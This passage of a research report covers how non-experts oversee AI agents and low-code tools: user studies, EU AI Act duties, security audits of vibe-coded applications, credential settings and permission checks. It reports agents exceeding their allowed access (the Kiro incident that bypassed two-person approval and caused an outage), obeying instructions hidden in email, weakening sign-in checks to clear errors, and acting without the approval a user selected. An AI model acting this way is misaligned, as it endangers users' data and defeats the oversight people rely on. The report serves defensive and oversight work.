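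People who know that chatbots make things up have a reason to doubt an agent's summary of its work. That knowledge does not prepare them for an agent that makes a payment it should not and reports it accurately, or one that follows instructions hidden in an email. The survey did not ask about such actions, so we do not know how many people would think of them.

### Whether skilled users see more failures

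In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied a random sample of about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. The sample came from a collection whose users had received free access in exchange for sharing their chats. AI models rated how skilfully each user worked, how complex the task was, and whether anything went wrong. The main analysis covers the 20,969 conversations left after the researchers removed two large batches of unusual ones.

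A failure counted as visible if the user gave some sign of it, such as objecting or correcting the answer. It counted as invisible if the conversation seemed to go fine but the user didn't get what they needed. Some conversations contained both kinds. The last two rows of the table come from multiplying the published percentages.

| | Most fluent users | Least fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with any failure | 64% | 24% |
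| Failures that were visible | 59% | 12% |
| Failures that were entirely invisible | 22% | 86% |
| All conversations with an entirely invisible failure | 14% | 21% |
| All conversations with a failure at least partly invisible | 26% | 21% |

Skilled users run into more failures. Potts and Sudhof explain that they attempt harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent users. Skilled users also question answers and refine their requests, which exposes problems and more often leads to a partial recovery, while the least fluent mostly accept what they get.

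Part of the difference between 59% and 12% comes from the definitions, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that skill helps people notice errors. The AI rater counted pushing back and refining requests as signs of fluency, and the same behaviour makes a failure visible. Fluency still predicted visible failures after the researchers controlled for conversation length and task complexity, but those controls do not remove the overlap. A failure would also count as invisible if the user spotted the mistake and left without comment.

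The last row of the table shows that about a quarter of skilled users' conversations contained a failure that was at least partly invisible, slightly more than among the least fluent users. This is probably because skilled users attempt harder tasks, but an operator who takes on harder tasks as her skill improves could end up missing as much as before.

The way fluent users work is also hard to apply to an agent that runs unattended. Nearly all the most fluent conversations involved going back and forth with the AI, while the least fluent users tended to hand over the task and take the result. The invoice agent is designed to let the office manager hand over the task and take the result. She can't question its reasoning when it runs at six in the morning, so she has to do the equivalent work beforehand, when she sets the rules, or afterwards, when she compares the results with the bank's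 records.

### Whether training helps people catch errors

If people recognise failures better when they see examples, a short course might help. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends teaching people about the limits of AI systems, including that a model's explanations of its own answers can misrepresent how it reached them. The recommendation is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that such lessons work.

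*Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2026) followed 36 graduate students, ranging from computer scientists to business students, in a data-analysis course for product managers. They first did 15-minute tasks, half of them with Google's Gemini assistant. After lectures and a live demonstration of how to use the assistant, they did longer assignments over two weeks each. The researchers measured how often students used AI in a particular way when they had a good opportunity to do so.

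Measures of the students' prompt quality rose by about 30% on average, but the students still took fewer than half of their opportunities to ask the assistant to criticise its work or explain code and errors. There was no control group, and the students had much more time after the demonstration, so the improvement in prompts can't all be credited to the lesson. Asking an AI system to criticise itself is a weak check in any case.

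The course's instructor explained that the assistant could not see students' data unless they gave it the details, and showed an example of it failing for that reason. Many students later assumed that it could see their data anyway. One novice repeatedly told the assistant not to use columns that did not exist, then gave up. A more experienced student with the same kind of error checked the data, found that the column's name began with a # sign, and gave the assistant the right name. Across the longer assignments, technical experience predicted success, but familiarity with AI did not.

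Other experiments have trained people to judge AI output, though not an agent's work. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) found that brief lessons from an expert made analysts more accurate at recognising real photographs, whereas similar training has often just made people more suspicious, so that they reject real pictures too. The paper also describes a comparison of five kinds of lesson, in which pointing out the flaws that image generators leave behind worked best.

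That result favours teaching concrete signs over general warnings, but a duplicate invoice has no visible flaw like the odd fingers or melted background of a generated image. Operators, too, can become overly suspicious after training. A manager who starts rejecting every third payment will catch more duplicates but will also reject valid payments and anger suppliers.

People who score higher on a test of AI literacy may not catch more errors. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who did a role-playing exercise about how language models learn scored 55.2 on a literacy scale, against 51.4 for a control group. The gains were clear on topics such as data and basic concepts. The difference was small enough to be chance on questions about detecting AI (5.16 against 4.89), and smaller still on recognising AI persuasion (5.53 against 5.42).

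None of these experiments trained people to supervise an agent, so an employer cannot use them to estimate how much a course would help. The closest result is the improvement after feedback in the gym experiment, but that feedback was not a training course.

A proper test of training would randomly assign operators to receive it or not, then plant errors in their agents' work, including changes nobody asked for. It would count the good work operators rejected as well as the errors they caught. Researchers would also need to test the operators again some weeks later to see whether any improvement had lasted.

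### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a general provision on AI literacy and stricter provisions for high-risk systems. It distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, from deployers, which use them in their work. The office manager's firm is a deployer, but a person who uses an agent for private errands is not.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, whatever the level of risk. Under its 2024 wording, providers and deployers must take measures to ensure "to their best extent" that their staff, and others who operate AI systems on their behalf, have a sufficient level of AI literacy. The measures should take account of these people's knowledge, experience and training, and of where and on whom they will use the system. Under this wording, a firm with an invoice agent has to consider what its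 office manager understands, even though paying invoices is not a high-risk use.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The European Commission originally proposed replacing the firms' duty in Article 4 with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy. Employers should therefore check the current consolidated text before relying on the 2024 wording.

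The Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26, which apply only to high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants or assessing a person's credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The classification depends on a system's purpose, not on whether it is an agent. If the office manager told her low-code tool to rank job applications as well as pay invoices, she could move her firm into the high-risk category without noticing.

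Article 14 is mainly a design rule that requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, spot unexpected behaviour and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The Act adds that they should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. The requirement for a working stop control addresses the kind of failure the Meta director had with her inbox. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker protection, because people who know about the bias can still miss errors.

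Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider.

The word "authority" matters as much as "competence". An office manager may recognise a bad payment but have no power to switch off an agent that her director likes. Authority can also pass to the agent by accident. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. This let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

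### What official guidance adds, and how to judge competence

Official guidance on agents is more concrete than the Act, though it is not legally binding. End-user responsibility is one of the four parts of the 2026 framework from Singapore's IMDA, alongside limits on risk, human accountability and technical controls. Under the framework, organisations should tell users what an agent can do, train them to use it properly, limit the agent's access and set approval points. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance focuses on security.

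A firm could adopt all these measures without finding out whether its office manager can recognise a bad payment. The EU's law has the same gap, because neither Article 4 nor Article 26 sets a test, a number of training hours or a minimum detection rate. Some flexibility is sensible, since a hospital and a twenty-person firm need different things, but it also means an hour of slides about hallucination might count as training for someone who approves payments.

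IMDA advises testing agents under realistic conditions, and a small firm could test the person who runs the agent in the same way. A colleague could include an already paid invoice in a batch of practice approvals and see whether the manager stops it, then ask her to cut off the agent's access and restore yesterday's spreadsheet. The exercise would take perhaps half an hour and show more about her competence than a certificate would.

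The result would hold only for the kind of error she faced because, as in the gym experiment, some errors are much harder to catch than others. An office manager who is competent to oversee an invoice agent may lack the skill to oversee the same tool a month later, when it offers to build the firm a customer database.

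## Security audits of applications and agents built with low-code tools

The office manager can tell whether a printer invoice looks right, but if she lets her tool build a customer database, she can't tell from the screen whether a stranger can read her customers' records. That depends on settings she may never see. Security audits search finished software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone read, change or do things they shouldn't.

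### What the tools hide

Low-code tools fall into two kinds. Application builders such as Lovable, Replit and Bolt write a program from a description and publish it on the web. Agent builders such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and n8n let users assemble an agent from written instructions and connectors (ready-made links to services such as a mailbox or a database). Both kinds make security decisions that users may not know about.

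| Decision | In an application builder | In an agent builder |
|---|---|---|
| Who may see or change which records | Rules in the database and the program's code | The permissions of whichever account the agent uses |
| Where the keys are | In the program's code or settings | In the platform's store of connections |
| Whose account does the work | The program's own connection to the database | The account of the person using the agent, or of the person who built it |
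| Who can reach it | Anyone with the web address, once it is published | Whoever the sharing settings include |

The research review *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes professional developers from people who build applications entirely through conversation with an AI. It predicts that the second group will have difficulty spotting vulnerabilities. It also describes a level of autonomy at which a person approves only the finished outcome, such as a published application. At that level, someone who can't read code can judge the application only by what appears on its screens.

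n8n stores the credentials for every connected system in one place, according to *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026). This means an operator doesn't have to paste a password into each workflow, but anyone who broke into that store could reach all the connected systems at once.

### A missing rule about rows

CVE-2025-48757, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, concerns websites that Lovable generated up to 15 April 2025. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the record in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes the problem to an insufficient "row-level security" policy, which sets who may read or change which rows of a database.

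Suppose the office manager's database has one row per customer, with an address and an unpaid balance. Customers sign in to see a page with their own details. If the only protection is that the page requests one row at a time, the other rows stay private only if everyone uses the page as intended. A row-level rule makes the database check every request and withhold other customers' rows. Where that rule was missing or too weak, people who had not signed in could read or alter the data. This is another silent failure, because the office manager could click through every page and see nothing wrong.

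*CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the vulnerability's severity as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. The security company Pluto Security, in *CVE-2025–48757*, instead blames the platform for insecure defaults and for failing to check whether the rules worked as intended, and reports that variants of the problem still occur.

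Lovable may be right about the contract, but a customer can accept responsibility for row-level rules without knowing what they are. Pluto Security has the better argument about prevention, because a platform can change a default for every customer at once. Someone at the firm still has to specify, for example, that sales staff may see all customer records while each customer may see only their own. A safe default would refuse access until they did, so a missing rule would show up as a page that didn't work.

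### An audit of 200 published applications

One catalogue entry doesn't show how common such flaws are. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) looked for them in applications already online. They selected these from GitHub projects containing traces of Lovable or Anthropic's Claude Code.

| Stage of selection | Projects left |
|---|---|
| Contained traces of Claude Code or Lovable | 74,800 |
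| Were documented applications or tools, neither tiny nor enormous | 38,078 |
| Were started by AI, which also made at least 90% of the recorded changes and wrote at least 90% of the code | 9,041 |
| Were web applications | 8,695 |
| Were publicly reachable online | 984 |
| Were drawn at random for the audit | 200 |

The median of the 9,041 applications had 8,254 lines of code, with just over eight days between its first and last recorded changes. That leaves little time to review so much code, even if the person in charge knows how.

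Two coding agents did the first round of auditing, each with two different sets of security instructions, so every application had four audits. These produced 11,150 reports, many describing the same flaw in different words. After merging duplicates and checking that AI had introduced each flaw, the researchers had 2,125 candidates. Another agent traced whether each flaw was reachable and tried a harmless test on the live site, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers then examined every remaining candidate and counted it only if both judged it exploitable.

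The final count was 1,186 vulnerabilities across 200 applications. Of those applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and the median among the 182 was six. The researchers rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities as critical (18.47%) or high (47.30%) severity.

Broken access control was the most common problem, affecting 64% of the applications. An application with this flaw doesn't properly check whether a person may see or do something. Injection, in which text from an outsider runs as a command, affected 54%, and faulty sign-in checks affected 51.5%. One healthcare provider's platform exposed a large amount of customer information.

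Keeping an application small helps somewhat. Applications with up to 5,000 lines of code averaged about two vulnerabilities, compared with 12 for those with more than 20,000 lines. But the smaller applications had more vulnerabilities per line, so a customer database is not safe just because it is simple.

Deng and colleagues also tested how much their method missed. Two outside security researchers reviewed 20 of the applications without seeing the reports and found nothing the audit had missed. The method found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, an application with a maintained list of vulnerabilities.

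The audit has several main weaknesses. It covers only open-source code on GitHub, and people who publish documented code there may be more technical than the average Lovable customer. Deng and colleagues don't record who the builders were, so they give no separate figure for non-experts. Claude Code also helped to audit applications that it had written. The human reviewers could reject false alarms but couldn't recover a flaw that all four audits had missed. The 91% figure includes applications with any vulnerability, however minor, whether or not anyone had exploited it.

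The audit also had no matched sample of applications written by people, so it can't show that vibe coding makes software less secure. The researchers cite industry figures in which access-control problems affect under 4% of applications, but they warn against comparing these directly with their 64%, because the applications and detection methods differ so much. A fair comparison would put human-written applications of similar size and purpose through the same four audits. That would settle whether vibe coding makes software less secure, but it might not settle the office manager's decision, because her alternative to a vibe-coded database is probably a spreadsheet with no public web address.

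### How the flaws got in

Two researchers read the code, its comments and its change history, and worked out what had caused each vulnerability. They sorted the causes into three classes.

| Class of cause | Vulnerabilities | How it happens | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge defect | 752 (63.4%) | Neither the user nor the agent recognises a security requirement, or one of them gets it wrong | Nobody asked for a check on what visitors type, so there is none |
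| Objective defect | 274 (23.1%) | The agent puts a working demonstration or a quick fix ahead of security | The agent weakens a sign-in check to get rid of an error |
| Memory defect | 160 (13.5%) | The agent loses track of something it should have finished or applied everywhere | A new protection covers new pages but not the old ones |

A memory defect can survive until publication, as happened with one sign-in page. When the agent wrote the page, the database had no place to store passwords, so the agent left a note in the code to add the password check later and let people in for now. Nobody acted on the note. The published page asked for an email address and a password, looked up the address, and signed the person in without checking the password.

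The owner could have used that page every day without suspecting anything, because the correct password worked. To find the flaw, she needed to try a wrong one. That takes no programming, but someone has to think of it, as with the made-up refund in the gym experiment. Unfinished tasks of this kind caused only 50 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities, but the researchers rated 90% of those critical or high in severity.

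With most of the vulnerabilities, a non-expert has less to test. More than half (658) arose because the agent left out ordinary safety requirements that the user had not mentioned. Another 72 came from steps that the agent left to the user. In one case, an application exported its database to backup files that the user was expected to keep out of the public code, but the user published them with everything else. An experienced developer might have caught this out of habit, but a beginner could reasonably see the backups as a good sign.

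In nine cases, the written instructions themselves were unsafe. One project's agent followed instructions to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which only shifts each letter along the alphabet, so that the key could go into the shared code. There were probably more such cases, because the researchers could identify them only when the instructions survived in the project's files.

### What better prompts, tools and models changed

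To see what might have prevented these flaws, Deng and colleagues chose 70 vulnerabilities and reconstructed each project from before the flaw appeared. They then asked an agent to build the same feature again, three times under each of eight set-ups. The basic set-up used a mid-range model, GPT-5.6 Terra, with a short request of the kind a non-expert might write, and each of the other seven changed one thing.

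| Change from the basic set-up | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Said that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Added a ready-made set of security instructions to the agent | 11.9% |
| Asked for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Asked the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Used a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% |
| Used a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% |
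| Wrote a long request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

The best result came from the phrase "ready for production", which anyone can type. It may work because it makes reliability part of the job, whereas a request to review the work leaves the agent to decide what to look for. The technical request did worst, apparently because the agent followed it literally and used less judgment. This is a problem for non-experts who copy an impressive-looking prompt from the internet, because they can't tell which of its details are unsafe and the agent may not overrule them.

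The team picked tasks that had already gone wrong once, and agents vary from run to run. In 22% of the combinations of task and set-up, the three identical runs did not all have the same result. Some tasks would therefore go right on a second attempt with any model, so the 25.7% doesn't show that newer models would have avoided three-quarters of the original flaws. A low figure in the table also doesn't mean that the new code worked or had no other flaws.

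In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw returned, the agent acknowledged the risk but still produced the unsafe code, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. An operator who sees such a warning should ask the agent to fix the problem before she publishes anything. She will still miss the flaw in the other 344 runs, where the agent did not acknowledge the risk.

### Whether security guidance breaks the program

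Asking for security can have drawbacks. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) first released in December 2025. It contains 186 requests to add a feature to real software, with hidden tests that check whether the feature works and whether it is secure. Human programmers first wrote each feature with a vulnerability and fixed it later, so the tasks are harder than average. They also show that people make the same mistakes.

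The researchers tested Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from May 2025, with three levels of guidance. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Guidance | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| A general reminder about security | 106 (57.0%) | 22 (11.8%) |
| The agent first picks the likely risks from a list | 93 (50.0%) | 27 (14.5%) |
| The researchers name the type of risk | 103 (55.4%) | 28 (15.1%) |

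When the agent had to look for risks itself, it produced five more features that were secure but 13 fewer that worked. The researchers suspect that it focused on security and neglected other requirements. A non-expert would notice the broken features at once but could not see the added security, so she might well conclude that the guidance was a mistake and remove it.

Newer models write working code more often, but most of it still fails security tests. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) tested six of them on 450 tasks in October 2026. Depending on the model, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the solutions worked. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share that were both working and secure, at 25.1%, so roughly two-thirds or more of each model's working solutions were insecure. The rise from 11.8% in SusVibes to 25.1% here doesn't measure progress, because the two benchmarks use different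 tasks. The tasks in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* also never mention security, so the results don't show what effect security guidance would have had.

In *SecureVibe* (September 2026), Wang, Peng and colleagues found signs that making code more secure can still make it less likely to work, but that this is avoidable. They trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 35B, in several ways. Training that relied on hints about specific risks made its code more secure but somewhat less likely to work, while training that rewarded it for passing both security and functional tests improved both. Only companies that train models can use this remedy. For the newest models, it remains uncertain how much adding security guidance to the request reduces the chance that the code works. Deng and colleagues' results suggest that a short, general request for secure code is a sensible place to start, followed by a check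 that everything still works.

### Agents that act as their maker

An office manager who uses an agent builder may have no code to check, so the risk lies mainly in the accounts she connects. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool within an agent can sign in to other services with the account of whoever is talking to the agent or with that of the person who built it, whom Microsoft calls the maker. If the tool uses the account of the person talking to the agent, that person gets only what their own account allows. Microsoft warns in its documentation that when a tool uses the maker's account, other people may be able to retrieve information or take actions that should be available only to the maker.

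People choose the second option for understandable reasons. In a January post on a Microsoft support forum, Duffy (2026) described an agent meant to answer colleagues' questions from ServiceNow, a system for managing requests within a company. He had read-only access and wanted the agent to use it on their behalf. A coworker told him about the "maker-provided credentials" setting, and it worked. Read-only access limits the damage in a case like his. But if the office manager used the same setting for her invoice agent so that a colleague could ask whether a supplier had been paid, the colleague might also be able to ask what the bank had written to her. *Inside Copilot Studio*, by the security company BeyondTrust, calls the practice an "anti-pattern", a common solution that causes trouble.

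When an application runs on its maker's account, the logs also show the maker as the author of everything it does, whoever asked for it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, ranks account impersonation second in its top ten for "citizen development", meaning software built by people outside the IT department. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a related problem in which services often can't distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person whose account it uses. If an agent changed a supplier's bank details overnight, the log might show the office manager as having made the change, and she might be unable to prove, or even find out, that the agent did it.

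Authorisation misuse, third on the list, covers connections that have too much access and last too long. In one of OWASP's hypothetical cases, an analyst who needs sales reports gives an application permission to read and write everything in the customer system. A colleague copies the application for another purpose. Months later the analyst has changed jobs, but both applications still run on the analyst's account. An office manager without technical knowledge can prevent this by keeping a record of which agents use whose accounts and checking it whenever someone leaves.

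The keys also often last too long. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source connectors that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools. About 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, which generally work for anyone who obtains a copy. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard way to grant an application limited access without sharing a password. Programmers publish and install most of these connectors, so the share may be quite different for the ready-made connectors in a low-code product.

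### Defaults, sharing and administrators

Copilot Studio's defaults are safer than the forum story might suggest, but they are confusing. In a security post on ten common mistakes with agents, Microsoft (2026) writes that tools use the end user's account by default and that makers get a warning when they switch to their own, but also that the maker's account is the default for "certain tools". According to Microsoft's documentation, makers can choose either option unless an administrator removes one. The control that blocks tools from using makers' accounts is off by default, and a notice reposted by the IT firm itelio gives its general release date as 25 August 2026.

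Blocking makers' accounts would break the office manager's invoice agent. Someone would have to be present to sign in, so any agent that runs on a schedule would fail. The invoice agent starts at six in the morning and needs a stored login of some kind. A separate account with least privilege would be better, and OWASP recommends this for applications that people share. But a twenty-person firm may have nobody whose job is to create one.

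Sharing an agent that runs on its maker's account gives every user the maker's access. Microsoft reports seeing agents that makers had shared with their whole organisation because it was quick, and others that anyone with the link could use because somebody had turned off the sign-in requirement for testing. In its main example, a member of a support team builds a help-desk agent, connects it to a customer database and decides it doesn't need a sign-in because it is only for internal use. The agent has more than half of the ten problems on Microsoft's list.

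Administrators can require sign-in, limit how many people a maker may share an agent with, and search an inventory for agents whose owners have left, but these steps are optional. Pluto Security reports that anyone with a licence for Power Apps, Microsoft's application builder, can create an agent, with no formal review by default. According to Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *RM566873* (2026), Microsoft was developing a check in July that would stop makers from sharing agents that depend on the makers' own credentials.

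There is no equivalent of the 91% for agent builders, so it is unclear how many agents have these problems. Microsoft says it sees the ten mistakes repeatedly but gives no counts, and it sells both the platform and the software that detects them. Outside researchers have little data to work with. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of n8n workflows that users had made public, notes that many working ones stay private and that the published files don't include credentials or records of live runs. An audit of those files could show which services an agent connects to, but not whose account it uses or what it did when it ran.

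### Whether a managed platform raises or lowers the risk

OWASP's main argument that low-code tools raise risk is that people without security training tend to assume that whatever the platform produces is safe, and choose the most readily available option. It ranks this problem, which it calls "blind trust", first on its citizen development list. OWASP's older list for low-code tools began with account impersonation and had no separate entry for blind trust. The newer list also covers AI-assisted coding and agents, where there is more unexamined output to trust. These rankings are expert judgments, illustrated largely with invented scenarios, so a firm can't use them to estimate how likely each problem is.

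The argument in favor of platforms is that they can provide protections the office manager would probably not set up herself, such as a test database, an encrypted vault for keys and nightly backups. A platform can provide these to every customer, including those who don't know they need them. Replit, for example, offers checkpoints and later separated test databases from live ones. Microsoft lets administrators confine risky connectors to a development environment. Even OWASP concludes that platforms should make the secure choice the easiest one. They can do this only because so many people depend on the same defaults.

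*Evaluating Workflow Automation Efficiency Using n8n* (2026), a small case study, found that automating a business process made it more efficient and reliable. The workflow followed fixed rules and used no AI, which is enough for some office tasks. The study left security, monitoring and recovery for future research, though novices most need the platform's help in these areas.

The audit of 200 applications is a rough test of this dispute. Lovable is a managed platform, while Claude Code is a programming tool that leaves more of the set-up to its user. If a managed platform made applications much safer, those built with Lovable should have had noticeably fewer flaws, but Deng and colleagues found vulnerabilities similarly widespread in both groups. The comparison is weak because the two products attract different people and projects, and because the audit looked for security flaws and did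 not measure whether Lovable's customers were better protected against losing their data.

Every customer needs backups and a sign-in page that checks passwords, so a platform can supply both by default. But only the firm knows which employees should see unpaid balances or use the invoice agent, so the platform can at most refuse access until someone decides, and warn about risky choices. Warnings may not achieve much, given how people treat permission prompts and because a maker who wants colleagues to have access has already decided to share the app or agent.

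Refusing access by default works only if the agent can't remove the restriction. In the audit, 100 vulnerabilities came from fixes that removed an error by weakening a protection. One agent responded to a sign-in error by adding a second way to sign in, with a fixed username and password written into the code. To the owner, this would have looked like a successful repair. A default that protects a non-expert therefore has to be one that neither she nor the agent can weaken to clear an error.

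Deng and colleagues advise treating generated applications as prototypes and not casually exposing them to real users. For the office manager, that could mean filling the customer database with invented names while she tries out the application, and paying someone with security training to examine it before any customer signs in.

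## Technical tests of checks made before an agent acts

Operators can put checks in front of an agent's actions to stop mistakes before they happen. For example, a database can refuse access until someone grants it. Some checks limit what the agent can do, whatever it decides. Others have a person or a second model judge each action first. Anthropic writes that it has put most of its engineering effort into limits, and that any probabilistic check will miss some cases.

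### What each check demands of the operator

| Check | How it could work for the invoice agent | What the manager must know or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted credentials | Its bank login can prepare payments but not release them | What each login can do |
| Sandbox | It can open one folder and contact approved services | Which folders and services the job needs |
| Test copy of live data | It processes last month's invoices with no bank behind the payment tool | Which awkward cases to include, and whether a real login is still connected |
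| Fixed rule | The bank rejects any payment over 2,000 euros | What a normal payment looks like |
| Preview of effects | Software lists who would receive money, and how much | Whether each effect is right |
| Approval of a whole plan | She approves the day's payments as one list | What is missing, and whether anything holds the agent to the list |
| Approval of each action | She approves every payment and message | Whether this action is right, every time |
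| Automated review | A second model allows or blocks each action | What the reviewer can see, and what happens after a block |

Measurements support sandboxing, both kinds of approval and automated review, though most come from companies that sell agents. The case for restricted credentials, test copies, previews and spending caps rests instead on good practice and on how the systems work. An experiment isn't needed to show that a bank will enforce a payment cap, but one could show how often managers choose a sensible limit.

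Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a strict form of restricted credentials in the web version of Claude Code. The agent never holds the real login to the service that stores the code. It sends each request to a separate program, using a key with fewer permissions. If the request changes only the permitted part of the project, the program adds the real login and forwards the request. A payment service could similarly hold the bank login and forward only payments to listed suppliers. The agent would then have no bank login to misuse, unless someone had left a copy in its files.

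Fixed rules work best when they apply to an action's effect, because agents can get round bans on particular commands. Rules that allow commands can also be broader than they look. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of those rules allow any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. A spending cap is easier to understand but can also have gaps. For example, two payments of 1,950 euros would both pass a per-payment cap of 2,000 euros unless the bank also limits the daily total.

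### Why a command tells a non-expert so little

Suppose the invoice agent wants to pay a roofing firm, and the permission prompt shows the request that the agent will send to the bank:

`create_transfer(payee="SUP-0419", amount=420000, currency="EUR", mode="instant")`

The manager would have to know that this bank counts in cents and that SUP-0419 is the roofing firm. A statement of effects would read: "Pays 4,200 euros to a supplier not paid before. The money leaves immediately."

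The most useful words, "not paid before", don't appear in the command, so software has to check the bank's payment history. It should also take the amount and the payee from the request itself, because a description written by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake. For the duplicate printer invoice, the same method would show "Pays 3,900 euros to the printer firm, which received 3,900 euros two weeks ago", and she could spot the problem with little thought.

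Some effects are harder to preview. If an email has an attachment, the software would have to open the file to detect that it lists every supplier's prices. No preview can show what the recipient will do with those prices.

To measure how people respond to dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, which fits the approval fatigue that developers describe.

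The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and all of them saw commands, so the result can't show whether a statement of effects would work better than a command. A fair test would show half the participants the command and the other half its effects, then count how many harmless and dangerous actions each group refused.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of single permission prompts. Many of those rejections may express a preference for another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch problems. Still, a plan gives the manager one list to read while she is thinking about the job. If it said "Pay the cleaning company, the paper supplier and the printer firm", she would have a good chance to object. After she approves the plan, something has to compare the agent's actions with it, because a model can depart from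 its plan.

### Five commercial agents and 21 research designs

An operator also needs to know whether a setting does what its label suggests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares five commercial agents, tried out in May and June 2026, with 21 research designs that let each user set permissions.

They used test accounts, connected a Gmail account or a folder where the product allowed it, and asked for the same task under each available setting. Then they withdrew the permission and tried again.

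| Agent | How it handled permission | What the user could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" | Switch off an automatic reviewer that sometimes gave the approval itself |
| Claude Cowork | Asked for access to files in a folder | Withdraw that access from an old session within the app |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked before every action that had a permission setting | Approve actions in advance |
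| ChatGPT, agent mode | Had no permission settings for its remote browser | Approve or deny its actions there |
| Codex | Asked by default, with optional automatic review | Choose automatic review for some tools only |

The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected. The log in the researchers' browser showed the request marked as needing no approval. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect a prompt. ChatGPT needed permission to open Gmail in chat mode but not in agent mode.

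Michael and Roesner's main criteria were little effort for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and deterministic enforcement, in which ordinary software applies the rule the same way every time. Twelve of the research designs reduced the user's effort, 11 had formal rules and 12 had deterministic enforcement, but none met all three criteria. The commercial agents mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and a model's judgement that users could barely see or control. They did better than the research designs at letting users change or withdraw a permission later, which only six of the 21 designs clearly allowed.

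A formal rule that the office manager can't read helps her only where it makes enforcement more reliable. The other two criteria affect her every day. She can also repeat the researchers' test without programming by connecting a spare mailbox, choosing "Needs approval", asking for a draft and seeing whether a prompt appears. She would need to repeat it after updates, because these products change quickly and their makers don't publish how the products handle permissions internally.

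### Effort, protection and the 84% figure

The trade-off between prompts and control is common across products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) analysed 59 papers, 21 products and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026. Of the 21 products, 16 let people set boundaries, 15 asked for approval during a run and 14 accepted written rules.

The researchers ran no user study, but they judge that approval protects well and demands the most attention, while boundaries demand less. Each click on "always allow" widens the boundaries, however, and only two products offered a way to narrow them again. Approval protects well only if the person reads the prompt, and most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command.

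More importantly for non-experts, Wang and colleagues found that developers and administrators can write rules that separate software enforces, but ordinary users mostly write plain-language instructions that the model is supposed to follow. They call this "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". The people with the least technical skill therefore get the weakest enforcement. Software could translate their instructions into enforceable rules, but one system that used a model to write the rules omitted nearly 30% of the necessary ones.

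A sandbox reduces permission prompts by limiting in advance where the agent can work. In Claude Code's version, the agent can change files only in its current folder, and it reaches the internet through a program that allows only approved addresses. Commands inside those limits run without a prompt, and Claude Code notifies the user of any attempt to go outside them. On 20 October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its "internal usage".

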